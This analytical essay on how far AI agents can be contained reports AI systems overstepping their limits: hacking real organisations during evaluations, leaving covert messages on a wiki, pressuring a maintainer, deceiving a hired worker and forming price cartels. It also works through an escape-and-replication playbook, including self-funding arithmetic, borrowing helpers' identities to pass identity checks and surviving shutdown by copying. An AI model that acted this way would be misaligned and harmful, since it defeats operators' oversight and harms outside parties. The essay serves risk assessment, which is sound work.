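Other agents may read what an AI system writes online. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that researchers traced to OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Permission to edit this little-used wiki was enough for the agents to leave messages for one another, and according to Fortune (2026) they kept doing so after the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links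 to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down, but OpenAI did not publicly disclose the episode at the time.

In other cases the readers are people. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. A human maintainer rejected the change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This happened during ordinary open-source work, not in a test. The agent had no authority over what went into matplotlib, but it could publish things about the maintainer that other people could read.

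### Where one operator's authority stops

Tracing an agent's effects outwards eventually leads to things its operator doesn't own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them by itself. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can act on the whole system alone. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

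A retailer's purchasing agent can work in all three settings. The retailer sets up both this agent and the model that reads its invoices, so it can correct a fault between them the same day. If the agent also orders through an industry marketplace, the marketplace's rules apply, and the retailer can complain about a supplier's faulty agent but can't repair it. When the purchasing agent writes to a firm it found on the open web, an agent the retailer knows nothing about may answer. No shared rules bind the two agents, and if the exchange goes badly, the retailer can do little except end it.

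Reid and colleagues expect failures that no single organisation's controls can address, because they arise from the interaction between agents rather than from either agent alone. For example, two purchasing agents could start a price war while each works exactly as its owner intended. The analysis covers only interactions between agents, but an organisation's authority is limited in the same way when its agent affects an ordinary website or a person. The retailer can delete a bad entry from its own price file, but if a supplier has already copied the entry into its records, the retailer has to ask the supplier to correct it.

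### How often errors happen and how soon staff find them

Suppose that one in every 100,000 of the purchasing agent's actions has an unauthorised effect outside the retailer. This rate is invented, but it would be respectable, since 99.999% of the agent's actions would have no such effect. At 2,000 actions a day, the agent takes 730,000 actions a year, so the retailer should expect about seven unauthorised effects a year, or one every 50 days.

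Whether the errors are independent doesn't change that average, but it does change how they are spread over time. If every action carries the same small risk regardless of what went before, the chance of a year without any unauthorised effect is *e*<sup>−7.3</sup>, or about 1 in 1,500. A clean year would then be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Suppose instead that errors come in batches of 73, because a bad note in the memory store makes the agent repeat a mistake until somebody notices. If one batch occurs every ten years on average, the expected number is still 7.3 a year, but about 90% of years will be clean, so the retailer can learn very little from a clean year.

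Suppose a system takes 2,000 actions a day and staff check 100 of them at random. At a minute each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes, and each action has a 5% chance of being checked. If exactly one action a day is harmful, staff catch the first one after 20 days on average, by which time about 19 others have gone through unnoticed. They catch one within 14 days slightly more than half the time, but about one time in 20 they have still found nothing after 60 days.

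These figures assume that the sample is random, that each day's draw is independent of the last, and that staff recognise a harmful action when they see it. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions, the average wait doubles to 40 days. If they all make the same mistake, such as trusting any invoice in the right format, they may never catch the problem, however many actions they check.

The result also changes if the harmful actions are correlated. If 20 occurred together on one day in every 20, the long-run average would still be one a day. Staff would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one that day, but all 20 might already have taken effect by the time they did.

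Correlation sometimes helps the retailer. If most trouble comes from messages to new contacts and unusually large orders, and there are 40 of these a day, staff can check them all in less time than the random sample takes. They would still need some random checks to test whether they were right about where the trouble comes from.

### Incidents disclosed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs of one of its own cybersecurity exercises, which involved seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI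 has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days, until AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI could do this on its own, but it needed help from GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of its exercises, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

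The compromise of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much larger. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five data sets. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) cites a lawsuit by the state of California, according to which about 1,200 agents took part in coordinating and about 700 in the attack itself. Reading all 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 293 hours.

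OpenAI had earlier opportunities to intervene. A monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents on the internet without permission. On 8 July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused and revoked their access to it, but OpenAI's own timeline shows agents back on the internet the same day. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, 23 days after the alert, and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI couldn't replace the login details that the agents had obtained, so it had to ask Hugging Face to do it.

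OpenAI disclosed more incidents over the autumn. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also reported that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

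By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), covers cases in which models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked the ideal restrictions, so the total is not a count of break-ins. The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and considered the Hugging Face compromise the most severe case it had found.

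California's complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported 27 cases. "Losing control" has a much weaker sense here than Bengio and colleagues give it, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports OpenAI's reply that it has notified affected organisations, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

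Anthropic found a similar problem when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, apparently because nobody had looked rather than because it was hard to find.

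Fortune (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the three models attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. The other two models each account for at least one more, so at least six runs went wrong. If staff had instead read one run in 20 at random, they would have had about a 74% chance of missing all six.

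The prompts in these evaluations told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company it ran the evaluations with, had left a live connection open. The agents therefore had what Stix and colleagues call an affordance, and their operators didn't know about it. An assessor who listed the agents' affordances from the written instructions would have left out internet access, the most important one.

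According to The Next Web, the model simply believed what it was told. Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, is less reassuring. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, but there was clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions. So the open connection explains how the package could reach the public, but it doesn't fully explain why the model uploaded it.

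### From tests to products in use

A retailer can't tell from these incidents how often an agent in ordinary use would do something similar. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI's agents lacked the safeguards its products have, and a research prototype the company had never released was mainly responsible. Anthropic also deliberately ran its models without their usual safeguards, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The agents in these incidents had also been assigned to break into something, whereas a retailer's purchasing agent is assigned to buy stock and normally has its safeguards on.

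Even for the tests, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. AISI found 10 cases in 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The Next Web reports that a search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, or one in 120 million. That rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the one from Anthropic's first search, although the two are based on nearly the same events. The larger search presumably included many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to reach the internet.

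The events were also not independent. In AISI's exercise, agents in later runs found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so some of the 10 runs are better understood as consequences of earlier ones. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared message board. The batches of 73 show the same kind of correlation, which means that incidents can't be expected to occur one at a time.

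Counts of known incidents may also be too low, partly because companies that have never searched their records have no incidents to report. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face case, but Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly a week and left out a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators deeper access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them is Apollo Research, which published the framework by Stix and colleagues.

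The delays probably carry over to other businesses better than the rates do. AISI took up to three days to notice, OpenAI took 23 days from its first alert to identify the victim, and Anthropic took about three months to look. All three employ security specialists and were testing precisely this kind of ability. A retailer with one IT manager is unlikely to be faster, unless its agent's ordinary work is so regular that anything strange stands out.

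Stopping an agent can also take much longer than detecting a problem. According to California's complaint, on 20 September OpenAI's systems detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The purchasing agent would take about 167 actions in two hours.

To apply these findings to an agent in use, an assessor has to know how much autonomy its operator has given it. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on actions and carry them out independently, and the software around the model can limit it by requiring a person's approval at certain points. They also reproduce a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which shows a rapid increase in the length of tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. The chart measures agents' ability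 rather than the autonomy their operators give them. A firm could require approval for every action a very able agent takes, or let a mediocre one run overnight without supervision.

The tasks in the chart are mostly in software engineering, which Reid and colleagues consider an exception because a program can check the results and errors show up quickly. In legal work, only a qualified person can judge whether the agent did well. Agents have therefore advanced fastest in one of the fields where they are easiest to supervise, and longer unsupervised runs may not be as safe in other fields.

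An operator can use its own logs to measure a single agent's autonomy. If the retailer's staff approve 40 of the purchasing agent's 2,000 daily actions in advance, the other 1,960 (98%) go ahead without prior approval. Most of those will be harmless, such as opening a price list. The assessor would want to know how many send something to an outsider or commit money, and how many of those the retailer could reverse the next morning without asking anybody.

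## Estimating what a system can obtain through markets and people

A retailer that closes its purchasing agent's email account assumes that the agent can't open another. That assumption is safe if the agent has no money and nobody outside the firm will help it. But an agent that can buy accounts, computing power and labour can replace what its operator takes away. A single purchase can also give the agent a new way to place orders, even if the retailer has listed all the existing ones.

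### Spending a budget and holding resources

The purchasing agent spends 200,000 dollars a week, but the money belongs to the retailer, and the bank will stop paying when the retailer tells it to. For containment, a resource is the system's own if the system can keep using it after its operator has tried to take it back. Legal ownership is beside the point. (Stolen card details would meet this definition until the bank cancelled the card.)

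An agent's spending can leave it with assets that nobody planned for it to have. If the agent pays for a year of web hosting in advance, or builds up credit with a supplier, the hosting or credit remains after the payment account is frozen. The retailer can cancel the hosting and claim back the credit if somebody knows about them. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of what the agent has prepaid and who can cancel it.

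AI agents are also getting more direct access to money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than 1,000 publicly listed connections through which agents can use financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents make transfers and trades, not only read and analyse data. The report didn't check whether the connections work as their publishers claim.

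### The self-support condition

A system can support itself only if, over time,

income ≥ computing rental + fees + losses.

Income here means the system's earnings minus what it pays for the goods it resells and the people it hires. Fees go to payment services, account providers and similar businesses. Losses include fraud, bad bargains and money that a bank freezes.

Suppose a model runs on eight rented processors at $2 an hour each, though real prices depend on the processor and the contract. Running all eight around the clock costs $384 a day, or $11,520 in a 30-day month. If fees take 5% of the system's income and losses take 10%, the remaining 85% has to cover the rental, so the system needs to earn about $13,550 a month.

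A system that earns less than it spends can still operate until its savings run out. With $50,000 in reserve and a monthly shortfall of $5,000, it would last ten months, long enough to do damage.

A system that earns more than it spends can expand. If its income exceeds the rental by 20% after fees and losses, it has 2,304 dollars a month to spare, and after five months it can pay the first month's rent on another eight processors and start a copy of itself there. Whether the copies can keep covering their costs depends on how much work is available. If each set of eight processors needs an income of 13,550 dollars a month and all the work the copies can find brings in 100,000 dollars a month, that work will support at most seven sets.

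This arithmetic assumes that the system has a copy of its model's weights, the billions of numbers a computer needs to run the model. Developers of the leading models mostly keep the weights on their own servers. A system without the weights can't run its model on rented processors, however much money it has, and must buy access from the developer. It then pays for usage instead of renting processors, which may well cost less because many customers share the same processors. But the developer can close the account, so the system could meet the condition every month and still depend on the developer's consent.

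It could also rent processors and run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Using data up to 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the replacement could read the purchasing agent's old notes, it might behave much as the agent had, and the retailer would be unable to stop it.

A misaligned purchasing agent may be more likely to meet the condition by diverting the retailer's money than by honest trade. The rental comes to $138,240 a year, about 1.3% of the $10.4 million that the agent spends for the retailer. Diverting that much requires no business skill if nobody reconciles the accounts carefully, so ordinary bookkeeping is also a containment measure.

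### Experiments in running a business

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, have studied how agents handle honest trade in real shops. In Project Vend, made public in June 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the next phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools, and the business grew to four vending machines in three cities. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding another agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

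But Claudius relied on people to run the business. They delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a human would check every purchase. Staff also stepped in when the agents made mistakes that could have led to losses. The agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also began negotiating with a prospective security guard over pay of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

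The sums were small as well. The chief executive wrote in one message that revenue for the quarter so far was about 2,650 dollars, against a target of 15,000. Even meeting the target would have brought in only 5,000 dollars a month before the cost of stock.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a larger business, a San Francisco shop named Andon Market that sells books, candles and games. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received a budget of 100,000 dollars, internet access and a company credit card. After five months the shop had taken about 20,000 dollars and the AI model had cost about as much, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging 48 dollars for a book that normally costs 25. Luna estimated that the shop needed about 500 dollars a day to break even, according to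 bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. The shop's takings have averaged around 130 dollars a day.

The published figures don't include all the costs. Rent is 7,500 dollars a month, so five months of rent and the model bill add up to 57,500 dollars. etailment reports that just over 60,000 dollars of the budget remained, so the shop had spent slightly less than 60,000 dollars, including its income from sales. That would leave at most 2,500 dollars for five months of stock and wages. Somebody else must therefore be paying for part of the business, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop's backers will cover rent and operations for three years. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, describes the shop as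 62,000 dollars down after only four months, which is hard to reconcile with etailment's figure. On either account Luna is far from supporting itself, because the shop takes in 4,000 dollars a month while rent and the model bill alone come to 11,500.

Simulations are cheaper to repeat than real-world tests. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, introduced a simulated vending business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Early models sometimes became incoherent while running it. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model couldn't stock the machine, declared the business closed, then sent an email labeled an emergency about the fees it was still being charged.

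The later edition, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000. In a competitive edition that summer, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

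| Business | What the figure counts | Dollars a month | Share of the 11,520-dollar rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, first five months | Takings before any costs | 4,000 | 35% |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | Final balance divided by 12 | 670 | 6% |
| Competitive edition, Claude Opus 5 | Final balance divided by 12 | 930 | 8% |
| Vending-Bench 2, strong human strategy (estimate) | Final balance divided by 12 | 5,250 | 46% |

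Even a well-run vending machine earns too little to pay for eight processors, so these scores can't show that a model is unable to support itself. A freelance programmer who charges 72 dollars an hour earns 11,520 dollars in 160 hours, and agents have advanced fastest in software, so an agent that sold programming work might earn far more than one that sold drinks.

### Competition and easy profit

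That plan is difficult because anyone can rent a capable model and sell programming work. Firms that do so openly don't pay for concealment or lose money when a bank freezes an account. If they bid the price of the work down to roughly their own costs, a system with those extra costs will make a loss.

The competitive vending test showed this on a small scale. The models all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. At a margin of 65 cents, a seller has to sell about 17,700 bottles a month to cover the rental. If the price war cuts the margin to 10 cents, the seller has to sell 115,200.

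Sellers can protect their margins by colluding. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. A cartel in a real market would be harder to maintain, because human sellers and newcomers would have to join it too.

Rivals also don't need to be sophisticated to outperform an AI agent. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on a simulated network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules.

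The business experiments are evidence only about lawful income. They don't establish a limit on what a system could gain from theft or fraud, because law-abiding firms don't compete there.

### Tests of replication skills

To escape its operator's control and keep running, a system would have to obtain its weights, get money or computing power, start copies of itself on new machines, and keep access to those machines while people tried to regain control. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* uses 20 evaluations to test parts of these tasks separately, where possible with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

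In the first results, from 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A task counts as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has a 50% chance of passing a task. The score is therefore useful for detecting an ability, but it poorly predicts what would happen if the first failure alerted somebody. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the test, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded on many components and were improving fast.

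The UK AI Security Institute later reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. The institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

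The need for a sequence makes a big difference. If four steps each work 60% of the time and are independent, all four work only 13% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 66%. So quite ordinary progress on each step could turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. (The steps probably aren't independent, since a model that is good at one may well be good at the next.)

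These results cover models released up to October 2025, and the institute had by then seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. More recent evidence is hard to assess. Live in the Future, a website but not an established research outlet, reports that the research group Palisade recorded an 81% success rate in a replication experiment in May 2026. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them easy targets with known weaknesses and suitable processors. The rate against well-maintained computers could be much lower.

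In the first RepliBench results, the models failed most clearly at identity checks. Banks and other financial firms must verify their customers' identities, and every model failed the institute's simple imitation of such a check. Renting computing power can also require one. The institute expected scores to improve substantially with better image generators, so the models' failure in 2025 is weak evidence that they would fail now. It also concluded that models would face significant barriers in traditional finance "without human enablers", and a person willing to use their own passport on a model's behalf may remove the identity problem altogether.

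### Hired helpers

The best-known case of a model using a hired worker dates from 2023. In a test before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 enlisted a worker through an online job site to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment.

By 2026, agents could recruit people without this sort of deception. Luna advertised on a job site and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. When one applicant said he couldn't see a face, Luna answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. It didn't always tell candidates this, according to bzh.life. Luna also found painters online, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them. Fortune reports that an agent at a café set up by Andon Labs handled every step of hiring a barista, from the advertisement to the offer.

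The law still required a human or a company behind each of these jobs. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had earlier lost track of the attendance policy it had written. When another employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through a payment service where it had no account, according to Entrepreneur.

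One of the shop's employees told the New York Times, "You can't have an AI boss with no humans". The shop is good evidence that people will take instructions from an AI system when a company guarantees their wages, but much weaker evidence that they would do so without the company.

RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026, comes closer to the case without an employer. Agents there can hire people for deliveries, photographs and other errands, and the workers receive cryptocurrency (Built In, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). A reporter who tried working there for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing in two days. The figures in Landes's *Rent-a-Human* are less certain. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied for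 a 40-dollar job collecting a parcel, but it remained undone. If those details are right, people were willing to sign up, but an agent couldn't yet count on getting an errand done.

### Persuaded helpers

A system without money would have to find people willing to help without pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people are in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. They shifted it 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

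In the remaining experiment, each participant could give any part of a real 1-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An AI system held to human typing speed and message length made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. An operator who limits how much an agent can write to outsiders might therefore also reduce its power to persuade them.

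Donating part of a small windfall demands much less of a person than working for an AI system. At 21.3 pence a conversation, a system would need about 47,000 conversations to raise 10,000 pounds, and half of the conversations in the experiment lasted ten minutes or more. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the money went to a well-known charity, not to the AI. The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The effect of AI on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked again after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that logins and verification on messaging platforms may stop a system from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

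Average effects may not be the right measure here, however. Unlike a fundraiser, who needs small donations from many people, a system that needs a bank account needs only one person to agree to a large request. If one user in 100,000 would agree, a service with 100 million users would have 1,000 potential helpers, but an experiment with a few thousand participants would probably include none.

### When people lend their names

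An identity check verifies who is opening an account but doesn't establish who will decide how to use it. A system can therefore get past the check without forged documents if helpers open accounts in their own names. The bank's terms may forbid this, and the bank may notice unusual payments, but only after the account is open. Helpers can sign contracts to rent processors for the system in the same way.

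Willing helpers also let an AI system work around its lack of legal standing. The system can't own money or sign a lease in its own right (some scholars propose giving AIs property and contract rights), but a helper can do both. The serious weakness of this arrangement is that the money then belongs to the helper, and the system can't sue if the helper keeps it. If the system spreads its savings evenly over many helpers and 5% of the remaining helpers leave with their share each month, about 46% of the savings will be gone after a year.

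Having many helpers makes each account easier to replace but makes secrecy harder. If each of 50 helpers independently has a 2% chance of going to the authorities in any month, there is a 64% chance that at least one will in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. Once investigators know about one account, they may recognise the others from the pattern of payments and close them all at once. However, a system does not need secrecy if its helpers see nothing wrong in what they are doing. A report to the authorities then achieves little unless someone is able and willing to act on it.

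Competition wouldn't weaken in the same way. Using fifty borrowed names wouldn't let the system charge customers more for programming or cold drinks, although unpaid labour would lower its costs. Helpers outside the developer also couldn't give the system its own weights. An employee of the developer might be able to, which is one reason for a developer to limit which staff can access the weights.

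Any estimate of how many people would lend an AI system an account is mostly guesswork. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, the UK AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. Users have also protested when developers retired models they were fond of. Most of these people would surely refuse to hand over a bank account. Besides any who would do it out of sympathy, some people would do it for a share of the money and others because they believed they were helping an ordinary business.

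The retailer can start by asking its two employees whether either has ever opened an account or paid for something in their own name because the purchasing agent asked. An employee who did so to save time may have given the agent a subscription that doesn't appear in the retailer's records and that only the employee can cancel.

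## Estimating what it would take to withdraw a system in use

The retailer can list the accounts and subscriptions it would have to close to stop its purchasing agent. It also has to estimate what it would lose by closing them, because a manager who expects months of empty shelves will want much stronger evidence of a fault than one who expects a bad week. The retailer may have to withdraw even a well-behaved agent. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could still happen even if developers had completely solved misalignment, because they are difficult to rule out in advance.

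### What decides whether anyone can stop a system

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it for every customer at once. A retailer that uses the model can stop only its own use, and a government can stop the model by ordering the developer to shut it down. The developer and the government lose this power over any copy that someone has downloaded. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the company was postponing a downloadable model partly because it couldn't take the model back once it was out.

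After such a release, each computer's owner controls whether the copy on it runs. The developer can stop offering the file and ask people to delete it, but a copy on a contractor's server will keep placing orders until the contractor stops it.

Stopping every copy of a widely copied system is hard, even if stopping any one copy is easy. Suppose the people responsible have a 99% chance of finding and stopping any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all the copies is 82% if there are 20, but less than 1% if there are 500. A surviving copy may do no harm if it has no money or tools, but it could undo the whole effort if it can start new copies.

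Withdrawing a model can be easier when older versions are available, because customers can go back to the previous one. But the problem can remain if the older version has the same fault or if the agent's saved notes carry it over.

Stopping a system is much easier to accept when a substitute is ready. US banks that are reviewing how to shut down their own AI agents are therefore also testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources. A backup that works in a small test also may not handle a much larger volume of loan applications.

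A backup also needs people who know the work. If a bank switched off its fraud detection agent and had nobody to take over, that would be a loss of control over fraud, in the broad sense in which Chin and colleagues use "loss of control".

If the retailer still employs its former buyers, withdrawing the agent would cost about 100,000 dollars in overtime, late deliveries and missed sales over one week. If the buyers have left, withdrawing the same agent would cost about 2 million dollars, because that weekly cost would continue for 20 weeks while the retailer recruited and trained new ones.

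### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Let *D* be the cost of withdrawal, *L* the loss that withdrawal would prevent if the suspected problem is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Withdrawing the system costs *D* whether or not there is a problem. Leaving it in place costs *pL* on average. Withdrawal is therefore worth its cost when *pL* > *D*, or

*p* > *D* / *L*.

Suppose the retailer suspects its agent of diverting payments and estimates *L* at 10 million dollars. It should withdraw the agent once the probability that it is diverting payments exceeds 1% if the retailer still employs its buyers, or 20% if it doesn't. One unexplained invoice might be enough to pass the lower threshold, but passing the higher one probably requires an investigation, and the agent can keep diverting money during it.

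*L* includes only the losses that withdrawal would prevent, which may be less than the total cost of the problem. If half the money is already gone, *L* falls to 5 million dollars and the threshold doubles to 40%. If *D* is larger than *L*, withdrawal isn't worth its cost even when the retailer is certain the problem is real.

The rule compares only two choices, and operators often have a third. Suppose the retailer, now without buyers, can stop the agent from paying new suppliers while it carries on with the old ones. This costs 200,000 dollars and prevents 6 million of the 10 million dollar loss. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

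| Probability that the problem is real | Do nothing | Block new suppliers | Withdraw the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 6.00 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Blocking new suppliers costs the least between about 3% and 45%. So the retailer can usefully act on much weaker evidence than the simple rule requires, but it needs stronger evidence to withdraw the agent altogether.

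The retailer could also wait for an audit. Suppose the partial measure isn't available, the audit would take a week to show whether the problem is real, and a real problem would cost another 500,000 dollars in that week. Waiting then costs 2.5 million dollars if the problem is real (the week's loss plus the withdrawal) and very little if it isn't. Immediate withdrawal costs 2 million either way, so waiting is better unless the probability of a real problem exceeds 80%. But if the agent could do all of its damage within the week, the audit would come too late, and the threshold would go back to 20%.

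The rule also doesn't account for who pays. If 8 million dollars of the 10 million would fall on suppliers and customers, the retailer's own *L* is only 2 million, which equals *D*. A retailer considering only its own finances would then have no reason to withdraw the agent, even if it were certain of the problem. An official who orders a shutdown, by contrast, doesn't pay for the disruption and may accept weaker evidence than the people who do.

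### Two models that customers lost

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because the change disrupted their work and others because they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within about a day, Altman announced that paying subscribers could have it back. The removal was only partial, since developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

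OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Some of them objected again, but OpenAI went ahead. The main problem with the first attempt was that it annoyed subscribers. That annoyance is hard to express in dollars, but six months of overlap had evidently reduced it.

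OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August mainly to simplify its menu, so it gave up little by bringing the model back. A company that believed a model was dangerous would have had more reason to refuse to restore it, so this case doesn't show that users can block a safety withdrawal.

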